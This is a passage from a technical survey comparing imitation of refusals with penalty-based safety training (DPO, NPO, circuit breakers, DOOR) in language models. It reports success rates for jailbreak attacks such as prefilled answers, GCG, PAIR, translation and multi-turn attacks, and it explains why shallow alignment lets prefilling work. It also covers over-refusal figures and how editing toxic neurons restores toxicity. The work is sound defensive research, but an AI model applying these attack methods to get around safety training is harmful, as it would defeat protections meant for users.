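| NPO-style penalty plus refusals | 1.7% | 26% | 7.2% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.4% | 19% | 10.0% |

The NPO-style penalty led to 18 refusals of safe prompts, compared with 14 for imitation, and blocked far more attacks. RMU also blocked more attacks than imitation, and it led to fewer refusals of safe prompts. On Llama, circuit breakers led to 13 such refusals, compared with 11 for imitation. Over-refusal therefore can't explain the whole advantage of suppressing harmful answers in this study, though the undertrained baseline might explain part of it.

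### DPO on unseen topics and attack styles

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested DPO with a stricter separation between training and test topics. Their dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 harmful requests in 27 topics, and they expanded these requests with 20 jailbreak styles. They trained on topics such as cybercrime, hate and violent crime, and tested on weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health. The training and test sets had no attack style in common, but both included variants of one attack family, ReNeLLM.

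Each model was trained to prefer safe responses from two other models over its own unsafe answers to the training prompts. This lowered attack success on unseen topics and styles by 10–30 percentage points across Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 preference pairs, except for the smallest Qwen model, which kept improving steadily.

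The main experiments show that DPO can transfer to new topics and disguises. They don't show that its penalty on harmful completions is responsible, because they include no run that only imitates the same safe answers. Egida's training data, unlike the Tsinghua data, also contained jailbreaks, so a model could learn to recognize disguised requests in general.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of training topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve. The amount of data mattered more than its variety. That fits the idea that penalizing a few harmful answers makes many others less likely, but the same pattern would appear if the model had simply become more likely to refuse in general.

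Over-refusal rose in some of the models. The researchers measured it with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of them after training on close to 4,000 pairs, while the other three models stayed fairly stable. When the researchers added data from other sources to reach 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of a harder subset. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The same amount of training data may therefore cause over-refusal in one model but not in another.

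### Imitating the reasons for a refusal

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, blame the failures of imitation on the text that models imitate. They argue that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to surface signs of harm rather than work out why a request is harmful. As evidence, they disabled the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning problem was true. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal states then fell to about chance on reasoning but still told safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This shows that telling safe answers from unsafe ones doesn't depend on those heads. It's weaker evidence about how the model decides to refuse, because a classifier can pick up differences that the model doesn't use.

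Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, changed the text the model imitates and added no penalty. Their model summarizes what the user wants, checks it against categories such as violence and privacy violations, and then refuses. For harmless requests, it runs the same check and then answers normally. The harmful requests came from a set of 4,994 introduced with circuit breakers, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in slang, unusual dialects and persuasive or role-play framings.

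They also trained one version on only plain requests with reasoning, and another on disguised requests without reasoning. The table shows attack success rates for Mistral-7B on attacks absent from all the training data.

| Attack | Original model | Reasoning, plain requests | Refusals, disguised requests | Reasoning, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that dictate a compliant opening | 92% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
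| Prompts that forbid refusals | 76% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Translation into Malayalam | 55% | 2% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 93% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 70% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| GCG | 89% | 50% | 88% | 38% |

Imitation without any penalty can transfer to many disguises that were missing from its training data, and with reasoning it can do so even when every training request is plain. GCG is the exception on Mistral, but on Llama-3.1-8B the full method stopped all GCG attacks in the test. The full method's advantage on Llama was clearest in translation, where attacks in Malayalam succeeded 3% of the time against the full method, 25% without reasoning and 11% without disguised requests in training.

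Yang and colleagues didn't test a version that left out both reasoning and disguises, as the Tsinghua baseline did. Much of the improvement might therefore come from having about 5,000 harmful requests instead of 100. The studies also used different judges and test requests.

In the same tests, a published circuit-breaker version of Mistral did worse than the full reasoning method on nearly every attack. PAIR succeeded against it 23% of the time and the Malayalam translations 43%, though GCG only 11%. This result favours imitation over suppression, but the reasoning model was also trained on the disguised requests, and the researchers didn't retrain the circuit-breaker model on their own data.

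Yang and colleagues also don't measure over-refusal in their main experiments. They test general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and a set of mathematics problems, but neither contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. This omission matters because a model can resist attacks by refusing too much. Llama trained without retain data resisted every attack, which would make it the best model in the study by attack success alone, but it scored zero on both ability tests, and Yang and colleagues describe it as overfitted to refusal.

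### Adding a penalty to plain and reasoned refusals

Hu and colleagues trained four base models to imitate either plain refusals or refusals with reasoning. They then added a preference stage, using ordinary DPO for the plain-refusal models and a variant, AW-DPO, for the reasoning models. AW-DPO applies DPO separately to the reasoning and the final answer. A judge model scores how harmful each part is, and the part whose score differs more between the preferred and rejected responses gets more weight. If the reasoning scores differ by 1 point and the final answer scores by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

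The split exists because a model sometimes reasons correctly but gives a harmful answer, or reasons badly but answers safely. Such mismatches made up about 15% of failures by the paper's count. The table shows the average success rate over 20 kinds of attack.

| Base model | Plain refusals | Plain refusals, then DPO | Reasoned refusals | Reasoned refusals, then AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
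| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

Imitating reasoned refusals worked better than imitating plain ones on all four models, and adding a preference stage (DPO) improved both. For three of the four models, DPO after plain refusals also beat reasoned refusals without DPO. But the preference stage used its own data, built from adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, so some of its benefit may come from those prompts and the extra training. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the researchers would have needed another run that imitated the preferred answers to the same prompts.

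Averages also hide a weakness in other languages. After training on plain refusals and with DPO, translated requests still succeeded 26.4% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 13.4% on Mistral-7B. With reasoned refusals and no preference stage, the rates were 7.8% and 8.2%. Against translated requests, changing the refusals these two models imitated helped more than adding a penalty for harmful completions to plain-refusal training.

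Tuning could change the results by more than the difference between DPO and AW-DPO. On Llama-3.2-3B, attack success with AW-DPO was 0.6% at the best learning rate. At a rate five times higher, attack success was 6.9% and the MMLU score fell from 48.5% to 26.1%, about what guessing would give. The study uses MMLU as its main test of usefulness and doesn't include over-refusal in its main comparison. Hu and colleagues report that DPO lowered Mistral's MMLU score to 41.45%, but their table lists the same score and spread for Llama 2, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

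### The same refusals with and without a penalty

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a study of Google's Gemma and Gemini models, comes closest to isolating the effect of the penalty. When a model refused a plain harmful request but complied with a disguised version, the researchers trained it to answer the disguised prompt with the refusal it had given to the plain one. This is ordinary imitation, using fresh text from the model itself.

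Their DPO run used the same prompts and refusals, with the refusal as the preferred answer, but added a penalty on the model's compliant reply to the disguised prompt, which served as the rejected answer. Depending on the model, this gave 830 to 1,330 training examples, all from HarmBench requests. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, choosing the one that best balanced refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

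The final tests used harmful requests from two other collections, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, and harmless prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak. The table shows the average of the two tests of each kind, rounded to whole percentages. A higher share of harmless prompts answered means less over-refusal.

| Model | Attack success: untrained | Attack success: imitation | Attack success: DPO | Harmless prompts answered: imitation | Harmless prompts answered: DPO |
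|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% | 9% | 12% | 80% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% | 10% | 8% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 27% | 22% | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 15% | 10% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 6% | 6% | 76% | 74% |

Most of the safety improvement came from imitating refusals. DPO had a lower average attack success rate than imitation on three of the five models, but by no more than about 5 percentage points. On Gemma 3 27B, that lower rate came with a ten-point drop in the share of harmless prompts answered.

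On Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 4B, the two methods were compared using roughly the same prompts and refusals, and their over-refusal rates on harmless prompts were about equal. For Gemma 2 27B, DPO did better on both attack tests. For Gemma 3 4B, it did better on ClearHarm (20.8% against 33.7%) but worse on WildGuardTest (23.6% against 20.3%). In the Tsinghua group's Mistral runs, over-refusal was also nearly equal and the safety results differed by tens of points, but the imitation model had been trained on only 100 plain requests and hadn't fitted them.

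The most likely reason the gaps differ so much is that the studies used different training prompts. A penalty can make up for a model's failure to recognize disguised requests if the model was trained to imitate refusals only after plain ones, but it has less room to help if that training also included disguised requests. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but adding disguised prompts to the Tsinghua baseline could test it.

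The source of the refusals could matter more than the penalty. In another run, the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on refusals by the older Gemma 2. The attack success rate on ClearHarm fell to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% when the model imitated its own refusals and 20.8% with DPO. The model also answered 81.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 92.4% with its own refusals. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on an older model's refusals had the opposite effect, leaving it less safe on ClearHarm but more willing to answer WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

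The researchers mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones and report only the combined rates, so these results don't measure performance on unseen disguises alone. The sets of harmless prompts are also small, with 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so two methods that look equal on over-refusal could differ by several percentage points.

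## Transfer to later points in an answer

Prefilling the start of a compliant answer tests whether a model can still stop partway through. In the Tsinghua study, imitating refusals didn't help Llama-3.1 stop, while combining refusals with an NPO-style penalty blocked every prefilling attack. Later work explains why imitation failed and shows that it can mostly succeed with different training examples.

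### Safety training that reaches only the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of its answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

On HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Starting the answers of the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely turns into instructions halfway through, so even a base model tends to continue a refusal as a refusal. A model can therefore do well on standard safety tests even if safety training changed little more than the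 opening of its answers.

To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version along harmful answers to the same 330 requests. At each position t of a harmful answer h, they computed the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

Dₜ = Σᵥ P_trained(v | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁) × log [P_trained(v | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁)]

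The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and Dₜ is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama and Gemma, Dₜ was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Training can make a whole harmful answer look suppressed by changing only its opening. Suppose it cuts the probability of the first token from 0.2 to one in a million and changes nothing else. The full answer becomes 200,000 times less likely, but if a tester supplies the first token, the rest is as likely as before. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it received only the requests. When testers also supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it responded harmfully 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

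Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data, where the example refusals people write decline from the first word. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never samples an answer that has begun to comply.

### Refusals that follow a harmful opening

Their remedy is to write the missing examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal r. The loss is ordinary imitation:

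L = −log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

A training example might contain the question about the scooter's GPS tracker, the first sentence of the instructions, and then "I cannot fulfill your request". The harmful tokens are only context, so the loss doesn't apply to them. However, raising the probability of "I" after that first sentence lowers the probability of the next word of the instructions, so imitation now suppresses harmful text in the middle of an answer too.

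Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 such examples, along with ordinary requests and the model's original answers to them. They left out the harmful opening half the time and otherwise chose its length at random, from 1 to 100 tokens. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | After the new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
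| Prefilled answer, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The KL divergence at later tokens also rose well above its earlier level. On a general helpfulness test, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance to GCG attacks improved less than resistance to prefilling attacks, although GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes a compliant opening likely.

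The success of such a small dataset suggests that the model could already detect the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the model's hidden states there. Those states distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the further the answer had progressed. The hidden states at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal, which may be why the model doesn't stop by itself.

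### A bound on how much late tokens can learn

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask why training a model on complete refusals mainly changes how its answers begin. They start from "autoregressive consistency", a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. Formally, for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of a training answer a probability above 1 − ε. They assume this holds for both refusals and harmful answers.

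If a token already has a probability near 1, small changes in the logits barely affect it. Lyu and colleagues show that the matrix of slopes linking logits to probabilities then has a norm below √(2ε). They also assume that the logits respond to changes in the weights by at most some constant C. For every late token, this gives

‖∇log P(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ)‖ < C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.14C, and with ε = 0.0001 it is 0.014C.

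The gradient of supervised fine-tuning is a sum of such terms over the refusal. DPO's gradient subtracts the terms for the harmful answer from those for the refusal and multiplies the result by a weight that never exceeds β. If every term for a late token is small, subtracting and reweighting them can't produce a large one, so the bound covers both losses. The theorem extends this to many gradient steps by induction. Each step weakens the model's consistency a little, but its predictions for late tokens stay close to their starting values.

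The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of two Llama base models on 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, which the researchers describe as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. At ε = 0.5 the bound is 2C. The softmax alone limits every token's gradient to √2 × C, or about 1.41C, so the bound adds nothing until probabilities pass roughly 0.62. The gradient on a refusal token's logit is still half as large at a probability of 0.5 as it is near zero. On these measurements, the model should still learn late tokens, but more slowly than the opening.

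The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough for the number of steps, which limits how far the model's weights can move in total. This limit matters more for a penalty than for imitation, because when a penalty lowers the probability of a token the model was confident in, its push on that token grows until DPO's weighting factor shrinks. The theorem therefore describes the start of DPO training better than the end of a long run with a small β. Lyu and colleagues trained no DPO models, so they didn't test the DPO half of the theorem.

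### DPO can reach late tokens without producing refusals

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how far into an answer the effect of DPO reaches. They applied DPO to versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that lacked the models' built-in safety training, using β = 0.1 and roughly 11,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They then computed how much DPO had lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers from held-out pairs.

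Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered log-probability by an average of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. The effect extended well past the opening, yet attacks that prefilled the start of a harmful answer still succeeded between 34.2% and 60.0% of the time. Training can make a particular harmful text extremely improbable throughout its length without making the model refuse after that text's opening, because the model can continue with different harmful text.

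Kumar and colleagues strengthened the effect by splitting the pairs into three stages, from easy to hard, and replacing the reference model with the current model between stages. Each replacement resets DPO's margin to zero, which restores the push that had faded. The average drop between tokens 20 and 100 rose to 9.0. The success rate of prefilled answers fell from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen, and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi. Over-refusal stayed near zero. The training used no refusals placed after harmful openings. Qi and colleagues, who did use them, reached much lower success rates, though on a different model.

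### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models simply continue what they have begun, a harmful passage anywhere in an answer should be able to make the rest harmful. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random position in a refusal and letting the model continue. More than 75% of the time, both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT continued without refusing.

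The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways on Qi and colleagues' 256 examples, always with ordinary data mixed in. One version imitated refusals given straight after the request. Another imitated refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. For the last version, they tried the harmful passage at 32 positions inside each refusal and picked the worst one for training. They scored each position by

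Φ = average log-probability of the harmful continuation − average log-probability of the likeliest refusal opening

The model then imitated the refusal from the position with the highest score. The table gives success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Refusals imitated | Prefilled, 25 | Prefilled, 100 | Inserted, 25 | Inserted, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the request | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
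| After a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| After the worst inserted passage | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the text before the refusal. They use the same requests, refusals and imitation loss, which provides a control that Qi and colleagues' main comparison lacks. Changing that text alone cut the success rate of 25-token prefilled answers from 75.3% to 3.8%.

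Protection also depends on which situations the training data covers. Training on harmful openings gave only partial protection against inserted passages, and that protection weakened when the passages were longer than the 50 tokens used in training. On Gemma, the version trained on inserted passages did worse against prefilled answers than the version trained on openings (13.8% versus 7.1% at 25 tokens).

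These rates come from a crude check that counts an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appears in the next 50 tokens. It therefore counts gibberish as a success and an apology followed by instructions as a failure. Lyu and colleagues also tested the insertion-trained Llama with HarmBench's own judge, where GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0%. But they compared it only with the original model, so the result doesn't show whether choosing the worst position helped more than the simpler training. They report no over-refusal rates, which matter here because the training rewards the model for breaking off in the middle of an answer.

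### DOOR: late refusals with a penalty

DOOR, the method of Zhao and colleagues, trains a model to imitate refusals placed after harmful openings of random length, and also applies NPO to the complete harmful answer. NPO makes the harmful text less likely, and the imitation term trains the model to refuse if that text has already begun.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. The original model generated the refusals, a compliant copy of it generated the harmful answers, and the researchers checked both by hand. They used β = 0.5 for every method with a penalty. The table shows attack success rates for Llama when 3 to 25 tokens of the answer are prefilled.

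| Training of Llama-3-8B | Prefilled answer | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| Imitation after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

W-DOOR, which weights each refusal token, was the most robust to prefilled answers on both models. The weights emphasized turning points such as "cannot" when a refusal followed a harmful opening, but mostly failed to pick out meaningful words when the data had no such openings. W-DOOR also lowered the probability of harmful text at later positions more than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that refusals and harmful answers share many ordinary words, so putting less weight on those words in the refusals interferes less with the penalty on harmful answers.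 The exact formula for the weights made little difference to robustness.

DOOR and W-DOOR barely reduced general ability on Llama. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 57.7% originally, 56.5% after DOOR and 57.3% after W-DOOR.

The over-refusal results are harder to interpret. The reported refusal rate on XSTest was 40.9% for the original Llama, 40.7% for DOOR and 44.0% for W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues describe the test set as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so the set may include unsafe ones that a model should refuse. They suspect that random cutting contributed to W-DOOR's higher rate, because the first few words of a harmful answer can be harmless, which teaches the model to refuse after harmless text.

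### Why attacks over several turns still worked

The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent-looking questions and work towards the harmful request over as many as ten turns. The test on Llama used 94 of these conversations. The original model's final answer was harmful in 49 of them and W-DOOR's in 42, a difference small enough to be due to chance. W-DOOR did better on Gemma, where it reduced the attacks' success rate from 55.4% to 34.7%, but DOOR only reduced it to 52.5%.

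The test was hard because the researchers kept only conversations that had already drawn harmful output from the original model. They used that model's replies as the earlier turns, so each trained model had to continue a conversation that had already gone wrong. The training data contained no such conversations, which Zhao and colleagues give as a likely reason for the weak results. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening also teaches a model to stop at harmful text, but the earlier turns in these conversations may contain nothing it should refuse.

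Suppressing internal states did better. A published circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B gave a harmful final answer in 21.3% of the conversations, although prefilled answers succeeded against it 33.8% of the time. It was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes another approach to multi-turn attacks by training the model to write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies. Training changed the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so the defence also has to protect the decision.

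### Why imitation and DPO changed places

In the Tsinghua study, prefilled answers succeeded against Llama 88% of the time after it was trained to imitate refusals, and 12% or 0% of the time after DPO, depending on β. Zhao and colleagues found that they succeeded less often after imitation (7.1%) than after DPO (21.0%).

Most of the reversal comes from the imitation results, where the training data changed. The Tsinghua model's training data had refusals only at the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues state that their imitation baseline is equivalent to Qi and colleagues' method, which also trains on refusals that follow harmful openings. Lyu and colleagues' control shows how much those openings matter.

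The comparison with DPO is less clear. DOOR's loss includes the harmful openings, but Zhao and colleagues trained DPO both with and without them, and their table doesn't show which version produced the 21.0%. If it was the version without them, the gap between 7.1% and 21.0% reflects differences in both the loss and the data. The data probably can't explain the whole gap, however. In a separate comparison, adding harmful openings improved every method, but it helped DPO less than imitation.

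The value of β also limited DPO. With β = 0.5, the weight on DPO's gradient falls to a fifth of its starting value once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown 81-fold, far sooner than with β = 0.1. If the whole change comes from a 100-token harmful answer, an average drop of about 4% in each token's probability is enough. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune β for each method, so their DPO result is weak evidence about DPO with a smaller β. The difference in β could also explain why they found DPO's changes concentrated in the first few tokens, while Kumar and colleagues, with β = 0.1, found large drops much later.

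Zhao and colleagues found that, once a harmful answer had begun, the DPO model gave refusal tokens even less probability than the original model did, a case of likelihood displacement. The imitation-based models gave those tokens far more probability. Penalizing the next word of the harmful instructions doesn't readily lead to "I cannot", because another way of continuing the instructions is usually more likely.

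### How much better refusal data can replace a penalty

DOOR and the imitation baseline both use refusals after harmful openings, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of what the penalty adds. DOOR cut the success rate of prefilled answers by 49.2 percentage points on Llama and 33.7 on Gemma, while imitation alone cut it by 47.6 and 33.6. With the right examples, imitation can therefore provide nearly all of the benefit against this kind of attack.

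The penalty added more against attacks that change the prompt. On Llama, imitation alone reduced GCG's success by 16.4 points, while DOOR, which adds the penalty, reduced it by 21.4. On Gemma, the reductions were 3.4 and 8.4 points. For AutoDAN on Llama, they were 6.2 and 10.3 points. Zhao and colleagues optimized these prompts against the original models and reused them on the trained ones, so prompts optimized against each trained model might have succeeded more often.

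These figures probably understate what a penalty can add, because NPO with β = 0.5 also fades early. Zhao and colleagues report that the Tsinghua group's NPO-style method stopped prefilled answers on Llama without training on refusals that follow harmful openings. A strong penalty may therefore be an alternative to better refusal data for stopping prefilled answers, but the two groups' tests differ, and neither group tried a range of penalty strengths with and without the new refusals.

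Better refusal data also takes more work to produce than plain refusals. To train a model to refuse halfway through a harmful answer, a developer has to collect or generate harmful answers to cut short. The developer could then penalize those same answers without any further data.

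## Whether the model suppresses a concept or a form of words

When a developer penalizes written instructions for disabling a scooter's GPS tracker, the model could learn to suppress the idea, which would make it unlikely to give the same help in any words. It could also learn to suppress only the penalized wording and still give the help in other words. Imitating refusals leaves the same doubt, because the model may learn to refuse requests for harmful help or only requests that contain words like "bomb".

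The two explanations predict different effects on text outside the training data:

| Text outside the training data | If training suppresses a concept | If training suppresses a form of words |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of penalized advice | Much less likely | Less likely only where the wording overlaps |
| The same advice in another language | Less likely, especially in languages the model represents much as it does English | Almost unchanged |
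| Advice on a different kind of harm | Less likely if the model represents harm in general | Less likely only in stock phrases |
| Harmless text that uses the same words | Almost unchanged | Less likely |

Results from the Tsinghua study suggest that the model suppresses neither a concept alone nor a form of words alone. The penalty suppressed "Here" at the start of harmful answers but not harmless ones, so the model had not simply learned to avoid the word. But the model also refused many of XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests that alarming words still influenced it.

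A concept can also be narrower than harm in general. A model might represent fraud, weapons and insults separately, so that penalizing one does not affect the others. Toxic language, meaning insults, threats and obscenity, is a useful case because researchers have traced its suppression to individual parts of the network.

### English training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

Translation is a good test of this because it keeps the meaning and changes nearly all the words. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 pairs of English continuations. Each pair followed the same opening, with the harmless continuation preferred over the toxic one.

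They then gave six models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, each in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automated classifier scored them. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | All |
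| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | All |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | Small add-on |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | Small add-on |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | Small add-on |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | Small add-on |

Toxicity fell even in languages such as Chinese, Arabic and Russian, which share few tokens with English, so overlapping words can't explain the result. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters. Training also made the text somewhat less fluent. The perplexity of mGPT's continuations, scored by a separate model, rose from 18.74 to 23.68.

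### Neurons that the languages share

Li and colleagues explain the transfer by looking at the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron j has a key vector k and a value vector v. For a hidden vector x, the MLP's output is

MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

The function σ keeps large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A neuron is therefore active when the hidden vector resembles its key, and then adds its value vector to the model's running computation. If that value vector resembles the vectors of certain tokens, those tokens become more likely.

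The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find a direction in mGPT's hidden vectors that distinguishes toxic English comments from harmless ones. They took the 100 neurons whose value vectors pointed most closely in that direction and found that 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of the 36 each promoted words on a single theme, such as sex or political corruption, in several languages. Toxic prompts in many other languages activated the same neurons, and these neurons became less active in every language after the English training.

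To check that these neurons contribute to toxicity, Li and colleagues turned down all 36 of them (out of 196,608) in the original model. Average toxicity across the languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning down these neurons is therefore enough to reduce toxicity, but DPO may also work through other neurons.

Toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. The researchers measured this similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's hidden vectors. Across languages, matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage reduction in toxicity, accounting for about half of the variation. Spanish, French, Dutch and similar languages benefited most, but they also share an alphabet and many related words with English, so overlapping tokens may have helped. Czech also uses the Latin alphabet, yet it was among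 the languages that benefited least, along with Hindi, Korean and Arabic. All four had little text in mGPT's pretraining data.

Safety training may transfer less well across languages when it targets harmful requests. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training against malicious instructions transferred poorly from English, even to a language as common as Chinese. One possible reason is that a few neurons can directly promote insults and obscenities, while instructions for a crime consist mostly of ordinary words. Li and colleagues also didn't train a model only to imitate the harmless continuations, so their study can't show that the penalty caused the transfer they observed.

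### DPO routes around the toxic neurons

The English pairs and the probing method came from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied GPT-2 medium, a small, old OpenAI model. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

The toxic value vectors had barely changed. Throughout the network, each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means identical directions). But earlier layers now added a small offset to the hidden vectors that reached the toxic neurons, so those vectors no longer matched the neurons' keys.

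Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and a toxic prompt produces the hidden vector (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the neuron is active. If training makes the earlier layers add (−2.5, 0) to that vector, the dot product becomes −0.5 and the neuron barely activates, although its own weights haven't changed.

The offset came from small shifts in many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which belong to neurons that are inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation, so its shifted value vector contributes a tiny amount in the opposite direction, and thousands of these contributions add up. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and widely spread because DPO discourages the model from moving far from its reference model, but they didn't test this.

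They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. Directly editing a few of the toxic neurons brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, which also suggests why later training might restore the behaviour.

Even a bypass can suppress a whole concept rather than only particular wording. After DPO training only in English, the toxic neurons in mGPT became less active in every language that Li and colleagues tested. But a bypass is weak because it has to work for every input. In the example above, an unusual prompt with the hidden vector (4, 1) would still have a dot product of 1.5 after the offset, so the neuron would stay active.

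Later work found that DPO does more than quiet toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examines larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measures how much each neuron contributes along the toxic direction:

contribution = activation × (value vector · toxic direction)

Training can reduce the total by lowering the activation of neurons that point towards toxicity or raising that of neurons that point away from it. The paper splits each kind by whether the activation was positive or negative before training, and all four groups help reduce toxicity, so DPO also strengthens neurons that work against toxic text. This is better evidence that the model suppresses a concept than if DPO had only silenced a few offensive words, but a probe that mainly detects offensive words could produce the same pattern.

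### An artificial language with safe and unsafe tasks

Jain and colleagues built an artificial language because meaning and wording are hard to vary separately in real text. Each input names two tasks and gives a passage of 15 to 25 tokens. A task replaces every token with another according to a fixed one-to-one rule, and the correct answer is the passage after both tasks have been applied. In the English request "design a bicycle", "design" would be the task and "bicycle" the passage.

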